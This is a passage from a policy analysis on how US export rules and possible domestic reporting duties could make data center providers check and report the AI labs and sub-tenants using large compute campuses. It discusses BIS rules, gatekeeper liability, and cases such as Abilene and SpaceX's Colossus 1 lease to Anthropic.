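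BIS treats a switch to a barred use after delivery as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever holds the chips then needs authorization, whether or not they took part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a license must warn recipients of this requirement.

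Data center operators can't answer such questions without changing their contracts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises clients to forbid use and resale by companies from restricted countries, reserve rights to audit and suspend customers, and track how much compute each customer group uses across linked sites. A frontier lab with a whole building to itself might well resist such audit rights, but the operator has a reason to insist because its supplier needs an answer.

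The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A data center operator could argue in court that BIS used the rule to claim authority it had asked Congress to grant.

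### Foreign data centers only

Lawyers describe the rule's reach differently. Katten and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) both refer to a data center "anywhere in the world". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes a rule about data centers outside the United States, and WilmerHale refers to shipments to "any foreign country". If the rule did cover data centers in the United States, Oracle's suppliers would have to ask who is using the one in Abilene, Texas.

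The narrower reading, that the rule covers only data centers outside the United States, is correct. According to National Law Review, Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a Texas data center has not left the country, so none of these restrictions applies. Note 3 refers to the "foreign data center", the preamble to data centers outside the United States, and BIS's press release to "third countries". "Worldwide" means that sites in allied countries such as Germany or Japan are not exempt.

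The strictest American rules on sub-tenants therefore apply to a data center in Johor, not to the three campuses described earlier. The unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have filled part of that gap. It would have done less about a foreign company renting from OpenAI, unless OpenAI counted as a provider or reseller.

However, American labs do use foreign sites. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. The United Arab Emirates gets favorable treatment on chip licenses, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that this does not override the data center control, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centers that American companies operate. So a supplier to such a campus would have to ask about the customers behind OpenAI, though nobody has that duty at OpenAI's flagship in Texas.

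### How small a slice the threshold catches

The threshold is tiny next to a frontier campus. The table shows 758 H100s as a share of each site, using Epoch AI's estimates for the three campuses and, for comparison, a site with 220,000 H100-class chips.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Share needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | about 1,000,000 | 0.08 percent |
| New Carlisle | about 818,000 | 0.09 percent |
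| A site of 220,000 chips | 220,000 | 0.34 percent |
| Lake Mariner, first building | about 59,000 | 1.3 percent |

A sub-tenant's 758 chips at Abilene would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts if power use were spread evenly, and nobody would notice them from satellite images or permits. "OpenAI uses Abilene" would still be true for practical purposes even if the sub-tenant held ten times as many. Confirming the main tenant's name, even with certainty, is therefore almost no evidence about whether a sub-tenant holds a slice of this size.

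A slice of 758 H100s is far too small to train a current frontier model in a reasonable time. At a third of peak speed, it would need about two and a half years to match the usual outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 758 chips would finish in about five months. BIS set the threshold at the scale of a good but not leading model, which makes sense for a rule against helping competitors catch up. A rule about frontier training could start far higher, and would then not cover a sub-tenant with 758 chips.

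What a provider should ask a known lab about its sub-tenants depends on the government's concern. If the concern is barred companies, the provider needs a list that includes sub-tenants using only a fraction of a percent of the site. If the concern is who trains the most powerful models, the provider could ask only about sub-tenants that have a large part of the site.

### Monthly reports in place of a license

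The November rule treats American companies differently in one provision, which adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers a high risk for diversion. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, but no license is necessary if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month.

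Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the reports under the exclusion. Katten's summary gives that duty to the American recipient, but the body of the same article gives it to the exporter. The report is due by the first business day of the month after each transaction. WilmerHale describes its contents as "detailed product information". None of these firms mentions what the recipient does with the chips.

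This looks like the arrangement the bank exemptions suggested, in which a regulator eases its scrutiny of a company it trusts and asks for regular information instead. If OpenAI built a campus in Malaysia, its chip supplier would not have to apply for a license under the five-country requirement, and BIS would get regular reports on deliveries. For a government that already knows who OpenAI is, those reports are probably more useful than checking its certificate of incorporation again.

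The resemblance is limited, though. BIS gave up a license application, which would have let it examine the whole deal, but kept the customer checks. The supplier would still have to ask the Malaysian site about its customers' ownership under section 744.24. The exclusion also depends on where a company is headquartered, so an unknown Delaware startup qualifies while a famous European lab does not. The reports track hardware, so they could show BIS that 50,000 chips had arrived in Johor but not how many of them a sub-tenant was using.

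A smaller exception in the same rule comes closer to giving permission in exchange for information about use. Compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop, is outside the data center control if the supplier submits a report. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. BIS therefore gets the customer's name, the amount of compute and its purpose together, which is most of what an official would want to know about a campus. The rule is unclear even here, because Katten reports that the preamble requires operators serving such systems to have a license after 90 days.

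### The customer everyone knows and the law bars

The well-known customers in the cases so far were allowed to be there, but some equally famous companies are not. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia's chips. Neither company needed to hide, because American rules, as BIS was then enforcing them, did not stop them from renting.

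BIS now says its 2023 rule always covered part of this. In its view, chips are "for" a barred company when that company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the compute. BIS invites companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. The operators had reason to be surprised, given what BIS had told them for years about selling computing capacity.

Nvidia seems to have anticipated the 50 percent line. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data center operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That would no longer be enough at large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s that rented 49 percent of its capacity to Chinese firms would be providing them with about 78 million TPP, more than six times the new threshold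 of 12 million. The 50 percent test is stricter only at sites with fewer than 1,516 H100s, where a customer can use more than half the chips without reaching 12 million TPP.

An identity check on a known customer such as ByteDance is still useful because the customer's identity determines whether the deal is legal. After the check, the operator can act on the customer's legal status and cannot later claim ignorance. The same test applies to existing arrangements. If INF Tech still rents the Jakarta racks, Indosat would need a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving it, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an application alone would not satisfy the deadline. BIS will review such applications case by case, so a barred customer may still get permission.

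Questions about intermediaries and owners are still useful when a barred customer is famous. ByteDance could rent through a Singapore subsidiary, or through a local cloud company that buys capacity from the site, and the operator would see only an unfamiliar name. A sensible operator would spend far more time checking a new company with no history that wants 2,000 chips for a year than a customer calling itself ByteDance.

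BIS has also tried making the known customer do the checking. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, allows some chips to be sold to China and Macau after case-by-case review. One condition is that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The license application already identifies the buyer, but BIS also wants assurance about the people who will log in later.

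Giving that job to the buyer is weak protection, because a Chinese cloud company has little reason to turn away a customer the US government dislikes, and American officials can't easily visit to see whether it did. Their main recourse is to refuse the next license. But only the buyer can see its own sub-tenants, and the same is true of OpenAI at Abilene. If the US government required OpenAI to screen anyone it sublets to and sign a statement about the result, it could enforce that far more easily than the same rule for a Chinese company, because OpenAI's records and staff are within reach of American courts.

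## Whether a provider can police its only tenant

A customer check is of little use unless the provider acts on a bad answer. Legal scholars call a private party in this position a gatekeeper, because it can stop someone else's misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. The usual example is an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalize gatekeepers for failing to step in.

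Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

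Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. He distinguished three roles a gatekeeper might play. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with bad customers, and a chaperone uses a long, close relationship to watch and influence a client.

### Penalties on the lab itself

The case for a gatekeeper is strongest when the government can't reach the wrongdoer. OpenAI and Anthropic have American offices, named executives and a lot to lose, so the government could fine them directly. But a fine deters a lab only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the lab gains by breaking the rule.

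Suppose a lab could gain $10 billion by ignoring a safety rule. With a 1 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter it, which is two-thirds of Anthropic's value at its IPO price. If a watchful provider raised the chance to 20 percent, the fine would only have to exceed $50 billion. A provider's main contribution at a famous lab's campus is therefore detection. Some harms are also too large for any fine to repair, so it is also useful to have somebody who can intervene early.

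For a provider to police misconduct, the law also has to forbid it. BIS has defined which users are forbidden at data centers abroad, but few American rules limit what a lab may train at Abilene, so Oracle would have little to enforce there for now.

Kraakman's condition that private incentives be inadequate is easy to meet. Providers already protect their buildings and chips and make sure they get paid, and they could put safety requirements in their terms of service, as Heim and colleagues suggest. But a provider loses money when it stops a paying tenant from doing something profitable. This makes a legal duty necessary, but it also makes it doubtful that the provider will carry out that duty well.

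### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to compute providers into five groups and judged how easily a customer could falsify or disguise each. Their analysis assumes the provider runs the machines. The table's last column estimates what data would still be available to a landlord who supplies only a building and power.

| Data | Provider that runs the machines | Can the tenant falsify or disguise it? | Landlord only |
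|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, payment data, and login times and addresses | Already collects them | Yes, much of it | Name and payment data |
| Billing data: hardware ordered and hours used | Already collects them | Hardly or not at all | Rent and electricity |
| Data on the whole cluster, such as power draw and traffic between machines | Already collects them | In part, probably at a cost in speed | The building's power draw |
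| Data on single machines, such as how busy the chips are | Some providers collect them | In part, probably at a cost in speed | None |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally can't see them | Not applicable | None |

The middle rows are the most useful at a campus whose tenant is already known. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the outside internet, while a site serving users has constant outside traffic. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that researchers mostly ran those workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data center, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. At that rate, a cloud company sorting 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. Errors are easier to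 handle with a single tenant, because Oracle could ask OpenAI about a puzzling pattern.

Billing data are the hardest to fake, but they may not show much at these campuses. SpaceX charges Anthropic a monthly fee for capacity, so the invoice alone would only set an upper limit on how much computing Anthropic did. SpaceX would need its own usage logs to tell whether the chips were busy or idle.

Labs also have a commercial reason to keep information from providers. In its final prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing products, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. A lab with that worry will resist closer monitoring in contract negotiations, and might pay extra for services that hide its work from the provider altogether.

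When the lab runs its own machines, as Anthropic may at its leased campus in Kentucky, the landlord can report how much electricity the building uses and whether the lab has paid its rent. It could notice a sudden shutdown, but it couldn't tell whether a change in power use came from a new sub-tenant or a new model. Heim and colleagues propose treating the lab as its own compute provider. This would close a loophole in the law, but the lab would be checking itself, whereas Kraakman's theory is about third parties.

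### How much revenue comes from one lab

Whether a provider will act on what it sees depends partly on how much revenue it would lose. SpaceX is the best-documented case. "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 percent in the third, or about $5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December. If SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would then account for about half of SpaceX's revenue.

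SpaceX has argued that it does not depend on Anthropic as a customer. American companies generally have to publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, and in May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it could easily rent the chips to others because computing for frontier AI was scarce, or use them for its own models. It also noted that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

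The argument about notice has since weakened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the original contract as a three-year deal. By October the two companies had amended their agreements to cover up to $120.5 billion, and neither could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The argument about scarcity is still plausible, though SpaceX made it to avoid publishing a contract. SpaceX does have another use for the chips, since the prospectus passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes describes the company training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II.

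The clearest figures for Oracle and CoreWeave date from 2025. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Oracle had just reported $455 billion in unfulfilled contracted orders. If that total included the whole deal, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of it.

By the end of that September, CoreWeave had agreements with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion, about 40 percent of its $55.6 billion order backlog. Microsoft was its largest customer by revenue, supplying 62 percent in 2024. OpenAI may account for more of CoreWeave's business than its own contracts indicate, because it also uses CoreWeave's chips through Google.

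Amazon and Google, by contrast, could each lose Anthropic as a customer and still do well. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and about $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033. That averages about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. In 2025, Amazon's sales exceeded $700 billion and those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, exceeded $400 billion, so Anthropic's minimum payments equal less than 2 percent of Amazon's sales and about 4 percent of Alphabet's.

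### Providers that own part of the tenant

Amazon and Google have far more at stake as shareholders. At the IPO price, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion, according to Lichtenberg. If shutting down a campus lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper, equal to nearly a year and a half of Anthropic's minimum payments.

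These non-voting stakes give the providers a reason to protect Anthropic but little power to influence it. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so it can't use its ownership to act as Kraakman's chaperone.

Other suppliers have smaller stakes. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia committed $10 billion to a private share sale alongside the IPO. At $83 a share, that buys about 0.9 percent of Anthropic, on top of anything Nvidia already held. Microsoft and four other suppliers shared the $6 billion left after Nvidia's and Google's purchases. Microsoft has a larger interest in OpenAI, holding roughly 27 percent after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization. Nvidia doesn't run these campuses, but BIS's November rule makes chip suppliers gatekeepers too by requiring them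 to ask foreign data centers about their customers.

The same companies compete with the labs, and Anthropic acknowledges this conflict of interest in its prospectus. A provider might overlook misconduct to protect its shares, or it might find a pretext to disrupt a rival. It is hard to predict which motive would be stronger, so a regulator reading the provider's reports would have to allow for both.

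### Cutting off access

A provider's strongest measure is to switch off the tenant's chips. Heim and colleagues consider this "highly feasible" for a whole account, because the provider controls the hardware and the software that manages it. Providers already do this to customers who break their terms. They cannot currently act against one dangerous model and leave the rest of the account alone, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data.

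An account at a single-tenant campus can cover hundreds of thousands of chips, so switching it off to stop one training run would also stop everything else there. Project Rainier was running mostly inference in October 2025, so a shutdown there could interrupt Claude for hospitals, banks and software companies that had done nothing wrong. Some of them would be Amazon's own customers, since about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the big cloud companies' marketplaces. Kraakman's concern about innocent third parties is therefore a strong argument against a full shutdown.

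Heim and colleagues list milder measures, such as slowing the tenant's access, reducing the number of chips available, or holding back new capacity until the lab proves it has met a legal requirement. Holding back new capacity suits a campus that opens one building at a time, because a delay would not interrupt existing service. Oracle had eight such chances to put pressure on OpenAI at Abilene, and at most two remained after September.

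Even a justified shutdown carries legal risk for the provider. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic can cancel its $110 billion commitment only if Amazon commits a material breach. If Amazon switched off the chips without clear legal authority, Anthropic's lawyers would certainly argue that this was such a breach. Amazon could lose both the lawsuit and the payments, so its own lawyers have good reason to advise against acting on suspicion alone.

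Both sides would also need time to recover. Construction at Abilene began in June 2024, and Oracle took until September 2026 to deliver six of the eight buildings, so a lab can't quickly replace a campus. It could move some work to other suppliers if they had room. Anthropic buys from at least six suppliers, so one provider acting alone would probably slow a training run without preventing it. That would not meet Kraakman's third condition, which requires the gatekeeper to succeed whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.

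To replace its only tenant, the provider would have to find another customer that wants an entire campus, and only a few companies do. At New Carlisle, a new tenant would also have to adapt its software to Amazon's own chips. Debts would continue in the meantime, and at Lake Mariner, Broadcom could become responsible for some of them.

How badly a shutdown would hurt the provider depends on the market for chips. If SpaceX is right that other customers are waiting, it could credibly threaten to cut Anthropic off, and Anthropic would have more to fear. In a glut, SpaceX would struggle to fill the empty campus. A government that relied on providers to make this threat would find them more willing in some years than in others.

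### What a legal duty changes

The main reply to this is that a law can make the decision for the provider. If a law required Oracle to act whenever a specified event occurred, Oracle could tell OpenAI that it had no choice, and OpenAI would get the same answer from every other American provider. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes public mandates, already in force elsewhere, that require large firms to reserve the right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo also warns that a badly designed mandate gives firms broad, unaccountable authority, which is a serious concern when a firm competes with the company it inspects.

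A duty removes the provider's discretion only where the trigger is clear. "Report suspicious use" lets the provider decide what is suspicious, and a provider that gets a third of its revenue from the tenant will probably be lenient. "Report any sub-tenant" or "report any new building before switching it on" would leave much less room for interpretation.

The penalty for ignoring the duty also has to be large enough that obeying is cheaper, and that amount depends on what the law requires. If SpaceX had to cut Anthropic off and the capacity then sat empty for three months, SpaceX would lose about $9.3 billion at the full monthly rate. If the government had a 50% chance of discovering that SpaceX had ignored the order, the penalty would have to exceed $18.6 billion for obeying to be cheaper. Filing a report would cost almost nothing by comparison, though SpaceX could still lose the tenant if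 the government acted on the report.

Modest penalties can change reporting. American banks reported large cash transactions far more often after the $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. SpaceX earned that much from Anthropic about every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The amount probably mattered less than the news that the government had started to enforce the law. But a bank with thousands of customers can report one of them without risking its business, and the law required banks to file reports, not to close accounts. The banks' response is therefore fairly good evidence that providers would report under threat of a penalty, but much weaker evidence that they would switch off a campus.

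A duty modeled on bank reporting would stop at that point. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes a proposal by the legal scholars Gadinis and Mangels to add a duty to gatekeepers' existing liability. Gatekeepers would have to report suspected wrongdoing by their clients but would not have to do anything else to stop it. At Abilene, Oracle would report its tenant and the government would decide whether to order a shutdown. Egan and Heim go further and would let the government require providers to deny access to particular customers. The two ideas fit together reasonably well, because a provider that switches off chips under a government order has a much stronger position in court than one acting on its own judgment.

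Liability can also discourage providers from monitoring their customers. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s against online services that carried users' messages. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed it could not screen what users uploaded and had no reason to know about the offending material. Prodigy lost in 1995 because it did screen messages, and the court therefore treated it as an editor. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive, and Congress overrode the decision in 1996. If a compute provider could be penalized only for what it knew, it would have the same reason to stop collecting data on its tenant's machines. BIS avoided this in its November rule by treating a missing answer as a warning sign. A domestic law could similarly require providers to keep specified records whether or not they suspected anything.

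Billing records would be the natural place to start, since the provider keeps them and the tenant can't easily alter them. OpenAI could mislabel a training run, but it couldn't make Oracle's records show fewer chips than Oracle had supplied. Those records also support Oracle's reported revenue, so Oracle would have trouble keeping one version for investors and another for the government. A provider that wanted to protect its tenant could more easily leave out the usage logs, which don't affect revenue under a fixed fee, and probably only an outside auditor with access to the machines would notice.

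## Notice when the tenant or the use changes

A provider does most of a customer check before the contract starts, and at the largest sites the answers can be out of date within months. Egan and Heim want providers to keep watching for changes, but the reports they propose are about high-risk customers. A change may matter to a government even when nobody involved is suspicious, as happened in May 2026 at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

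### From Grok to Claude at Colossus 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 to develop its Grok models. By reusing the shell of an old factory, it got the first cluster of chips running in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The site grew to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A customer check would have had little to examine then, since xAI owned the chips, ran the machines and did the computing itself.

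SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it was taking all of the capacity at Colossus 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* puts that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips, due within a month. Colossus 1 had a single user before and after the deal, but the new user was one of Grok's main competitors.

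SpaceX seems to have had trouble using the site itself. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* summarizes a report by Mirae Asset, a South Korean investment bank, which estimates that the site held about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a large training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step. Colossus 1 reportedly used only 11 percent of its theoretical computing power, against 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. The 11 percent figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. But Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a separate Bloomberg report of delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. According to Mirae, xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2.

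Inference suits a mixed site better because it consists of many separate requests that don't have to run in step. Anthropic also linked the deal to higher limits for its customers. It promised to double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying users, and raised the limit for its lowest tier of Opus API customers from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* also reports that the compute would go mainly to inference. This is good evidence of what Anthropic planned in May, but no public document commits it to keep using the site that way.

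### The contract, as each company described it

Anthropic's announcement gave no price, length or exit terms. These terms came out in pieces because both companies sold shares to the public in the same year. Willison quotes the terms from SpaceX's first S-1, which SpaceX amended twelve days later. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that in September Reuters saw a higher total in Anthropic's IPO paperwork. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the October version of that paperwork.

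| 2026 | Document | Capacity | Payment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 20 | SpaceX's S-1 | Capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in May and June | 90 days' notice by either side |
| June 1 | SpaceX's amended S-1 | About 325,000 chips at the two sites | Same | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
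| September 30 | Reuters report on Anthropic's IPO paperwork | Nvidia chips in SpaceX data centers | Up to $84.5 billion | Three months' notice |
| October 26 | Anthropic's S-1 | Nvidia chips in SpaceX data centers | Up to $120.5 billion, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

The capacity grew first. On May 20, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown posted on X that the company would add GB200 chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). If Colossus 1 supplied 220,000 of the 325,000 chips, Colossus 2 supplied roughly 100,000.

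It isn't clear whether the companies added the initial three months after May 20 or SpaceX left them out of its first description. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease on May 28, which fits three months plus 90 days. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him as writing that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". SpaceX's amended S-1 likewise describes the contract as leaving SpaceX free to reallocate the capacity to its own projects.

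Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that under the October terms the earliest exit dates are early April and the end of May 2027, and that much of the replacement capacity Anthropic has lined up arrives later. Exit dates show an official how long a record of who uses the site will stay reliable.

The October figures also don't show how many chips Anthropic rents. At the June rate, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour. If it still paid that rate, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 chips, but it may instead be renting fewer, newer chips or paying more for each one. Musk was aiming to have more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, so 800,000 is not impossible. In that case, Anthropic could be the main user of Colossus 2 as well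 as Colossus 1. An outsider can't tell from the filings which of the two companies uses most of the world's largest known AI data center.

### Abilene's expansion

The planned tenant for an expansion at Abilene changed before the expansion was built. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their expansion plan after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the space. Later that month, Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt project there for Microsoft instead.

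An official who relied on OpenAI's announced plans would have credited it with 900 megawatts that went to another company. A rule requiring notice only when one tenant replaces another would not have corrected the mistake, because OpenAI never moved into the expansion. The rule would have to require notice whenever a company signs for a large block of capacity.

Knowing that the tenant is Microsoft doesn't show who will use the chips, either. Microsoft sells compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the lab that gave up the space could return to it as Microsoft's customer.

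### The parts of a change notice

A change notice is a required report to an authority that a campus has a new tenant or a different kind of use. No American law is known to require one for a domestic data center, so whoever writes the rule has to decide what triggers a notice, who files it, by when, what it must include, and what the authority may do afterwards.

**Trigger.** A sensible minimum size is a block of 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of peak speed, such a block would match the usual outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute in about 70 days. Above that size, any of these events would require a notice:

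- A company signs for the use of the block.
- The block's main use switches between training and inference.
- Control of the tenant, or of the company running the machines, passes to a different person or parent company.
- The number of chips a tenant uses across one provider's linked sites rises or falls by a quarter.

The last event would have caught Anthropic's move into Colossus 2, which increased its chips by nearly half.

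The company that runs the machines should report new tenants and changes in size, because it has the contract and the billing records. The lab should report a switch between training and inference, since the provider can't reliably see what the work is for. A company should report its own change of control. A lab that runs its own campus would file all of these reports.

The provider would file notice of a new tenant within five business days of signing, and always before the tenant gets access. If the use changes, the lab would have ten business days after the change to file. Labs can use software to change what a hall does, so requiring notice beforehand would force them to predict their own workloads.

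In the notice, the filer would give the site, the number and type of chips, the previous and new users, the main use before and after, the start date, and the earliest date either side can end the contract. The filer would also state whether the provider can take the capacity back and where the previous work has gone, but would not need to include the price or details of the models.

The authority would keep the record, ask follow-up questions, and pass the information to other agencies that need it. It could fine a company for a late or false notice. It could not delay or forbid the change, so the notice requirement would be much less restrictive than a license.

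### A notice for Colossus 1

The table contains a draft of SpaceX's notice for the May deal, written from facts that are now public. The last column shows when an outsider could first have learned each fact.

| Item | Entry | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| New user | Anthropic, PBC | May 6 |
| Previous user and use | xAI, developing Grok | Known beforehand |
| Where the previous work went | Colossus 2 | Partly on May 20, when SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 there |
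| Chips | About 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s | Total on May 6; the split only as Mirae's estimate |
| Main use | Inference | Implied on May 6 by Anthropic's higher usage limits |
| End date | May 2029 | May 20 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | June 1 |
| Can SpaceX take capacity back? | Yes | By June 1 |

A government would have learned from the announcement the new tenant's name, the size of the site and roughly what Anthropic wanted it for. It would not have learned how long the arrangement would last, that SpaceX could take the site back, or where Grok's training had gone. The last of these may matter most to an official who follows frontier training, because they need to know which site to watch next.

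Most of the missing items became public within 26 days, but only because SpaceX was about to sell shares. Details of the larger October deal became public because Anthropic was too. Neither company will go public again, so if they change their agreements next spring, outsiders may have to infer the change from a revenue line.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose Anthropic moved one hall at Colossus 1 from inference to training. The provider, the tenant and the contract would stay the same, and Anthropic would file the notice. The authority would have to rely on Anthropic's honesty unless it could check the provider's data on how the chips behave. The hardware would make some false claims harder to believe. After SpaceX's experience, a claim to be training a frontier model across all 220,000 mixed chips would be doubtful, but a hall with only GB200s would suit either use.

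A merger can change who controls the compute without any physical change to the data center. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a mild example, because Musk controlled both companies and SpaceX's accounts treat them as under common control. A check of beneficial owners alone would have found Musk both before and after the purchase. The definition above would still require a notice, because xAI had a new parent company. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic three months later, so a notice in February would have been relevant even if it might have seemed pointless at the time.

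SpaceX's deal with the programming company Cursor is a harder case. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute, work with it on improving models including Grok, and possibly develop new models jointly. SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it decided not to, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for deferred services. These agreements made Cursor a customer, a partner in developing models and a likely subsidiary in the same month. SpaceX has since filed a merger agreement with Cursor.

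SpaceX would file a notice when Cursor first signed for compute, if the block was large enough, and Cursor would file one when the purchase closed. An option to buy is not yet control, but SpaceX had a ten-billion-dollar incentive to go through with this one. It would be reasonable to require the first notice to list any such option. Otherwise an official would record Cursor as an independent customer without knowing that SpaceX had an option to buy it.

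A lab might also lend a cluster to a military user. The provider would still bill the lab, so a rule based on contracts would miss the change. The trigger should therefore depend on who directs the work, as with any sub-tenant. Ten thousand chips may be too high a minimum here, since a defense project could matter at a much smaller scale.

If the borrower were the American military, the notice might be secret. The defense department could then notify a few cleared officials at the civilian agency, and the lab would file nothing. This would be awkward for the agency, which would have a public-facing record it knew to be wrong. An exemption that did not inform the agency at all would be worse, because its officials might plan around a cluster that was no longer doing civilian work. A foreign military user should get no exemption.

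The most difficult case is a hall that does both training and inference. Demand for chatbots falls at night, and a lab can use the idle chips for training. A notice for every switch would mean two a day, or 730 a year for one hall. To reduce that number, the rule could label a hall "training" when training takes more than 60 percent of its chip-hours over 30 days, and "inference" when the share falls below 40 percent. Between those thresholds, the hall would keep its existing label.

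Suppose a hall trains for 8 hours a night, or 33 percent of the day. If the lab extends that to 13 hours, the share rises to 54 percent and the lab doesn't have to file anything. If it extends training to 15 hours, the 30-day average rises toward 62.5 percent and passes 60 percent on the 28th day, so the lab would file once.

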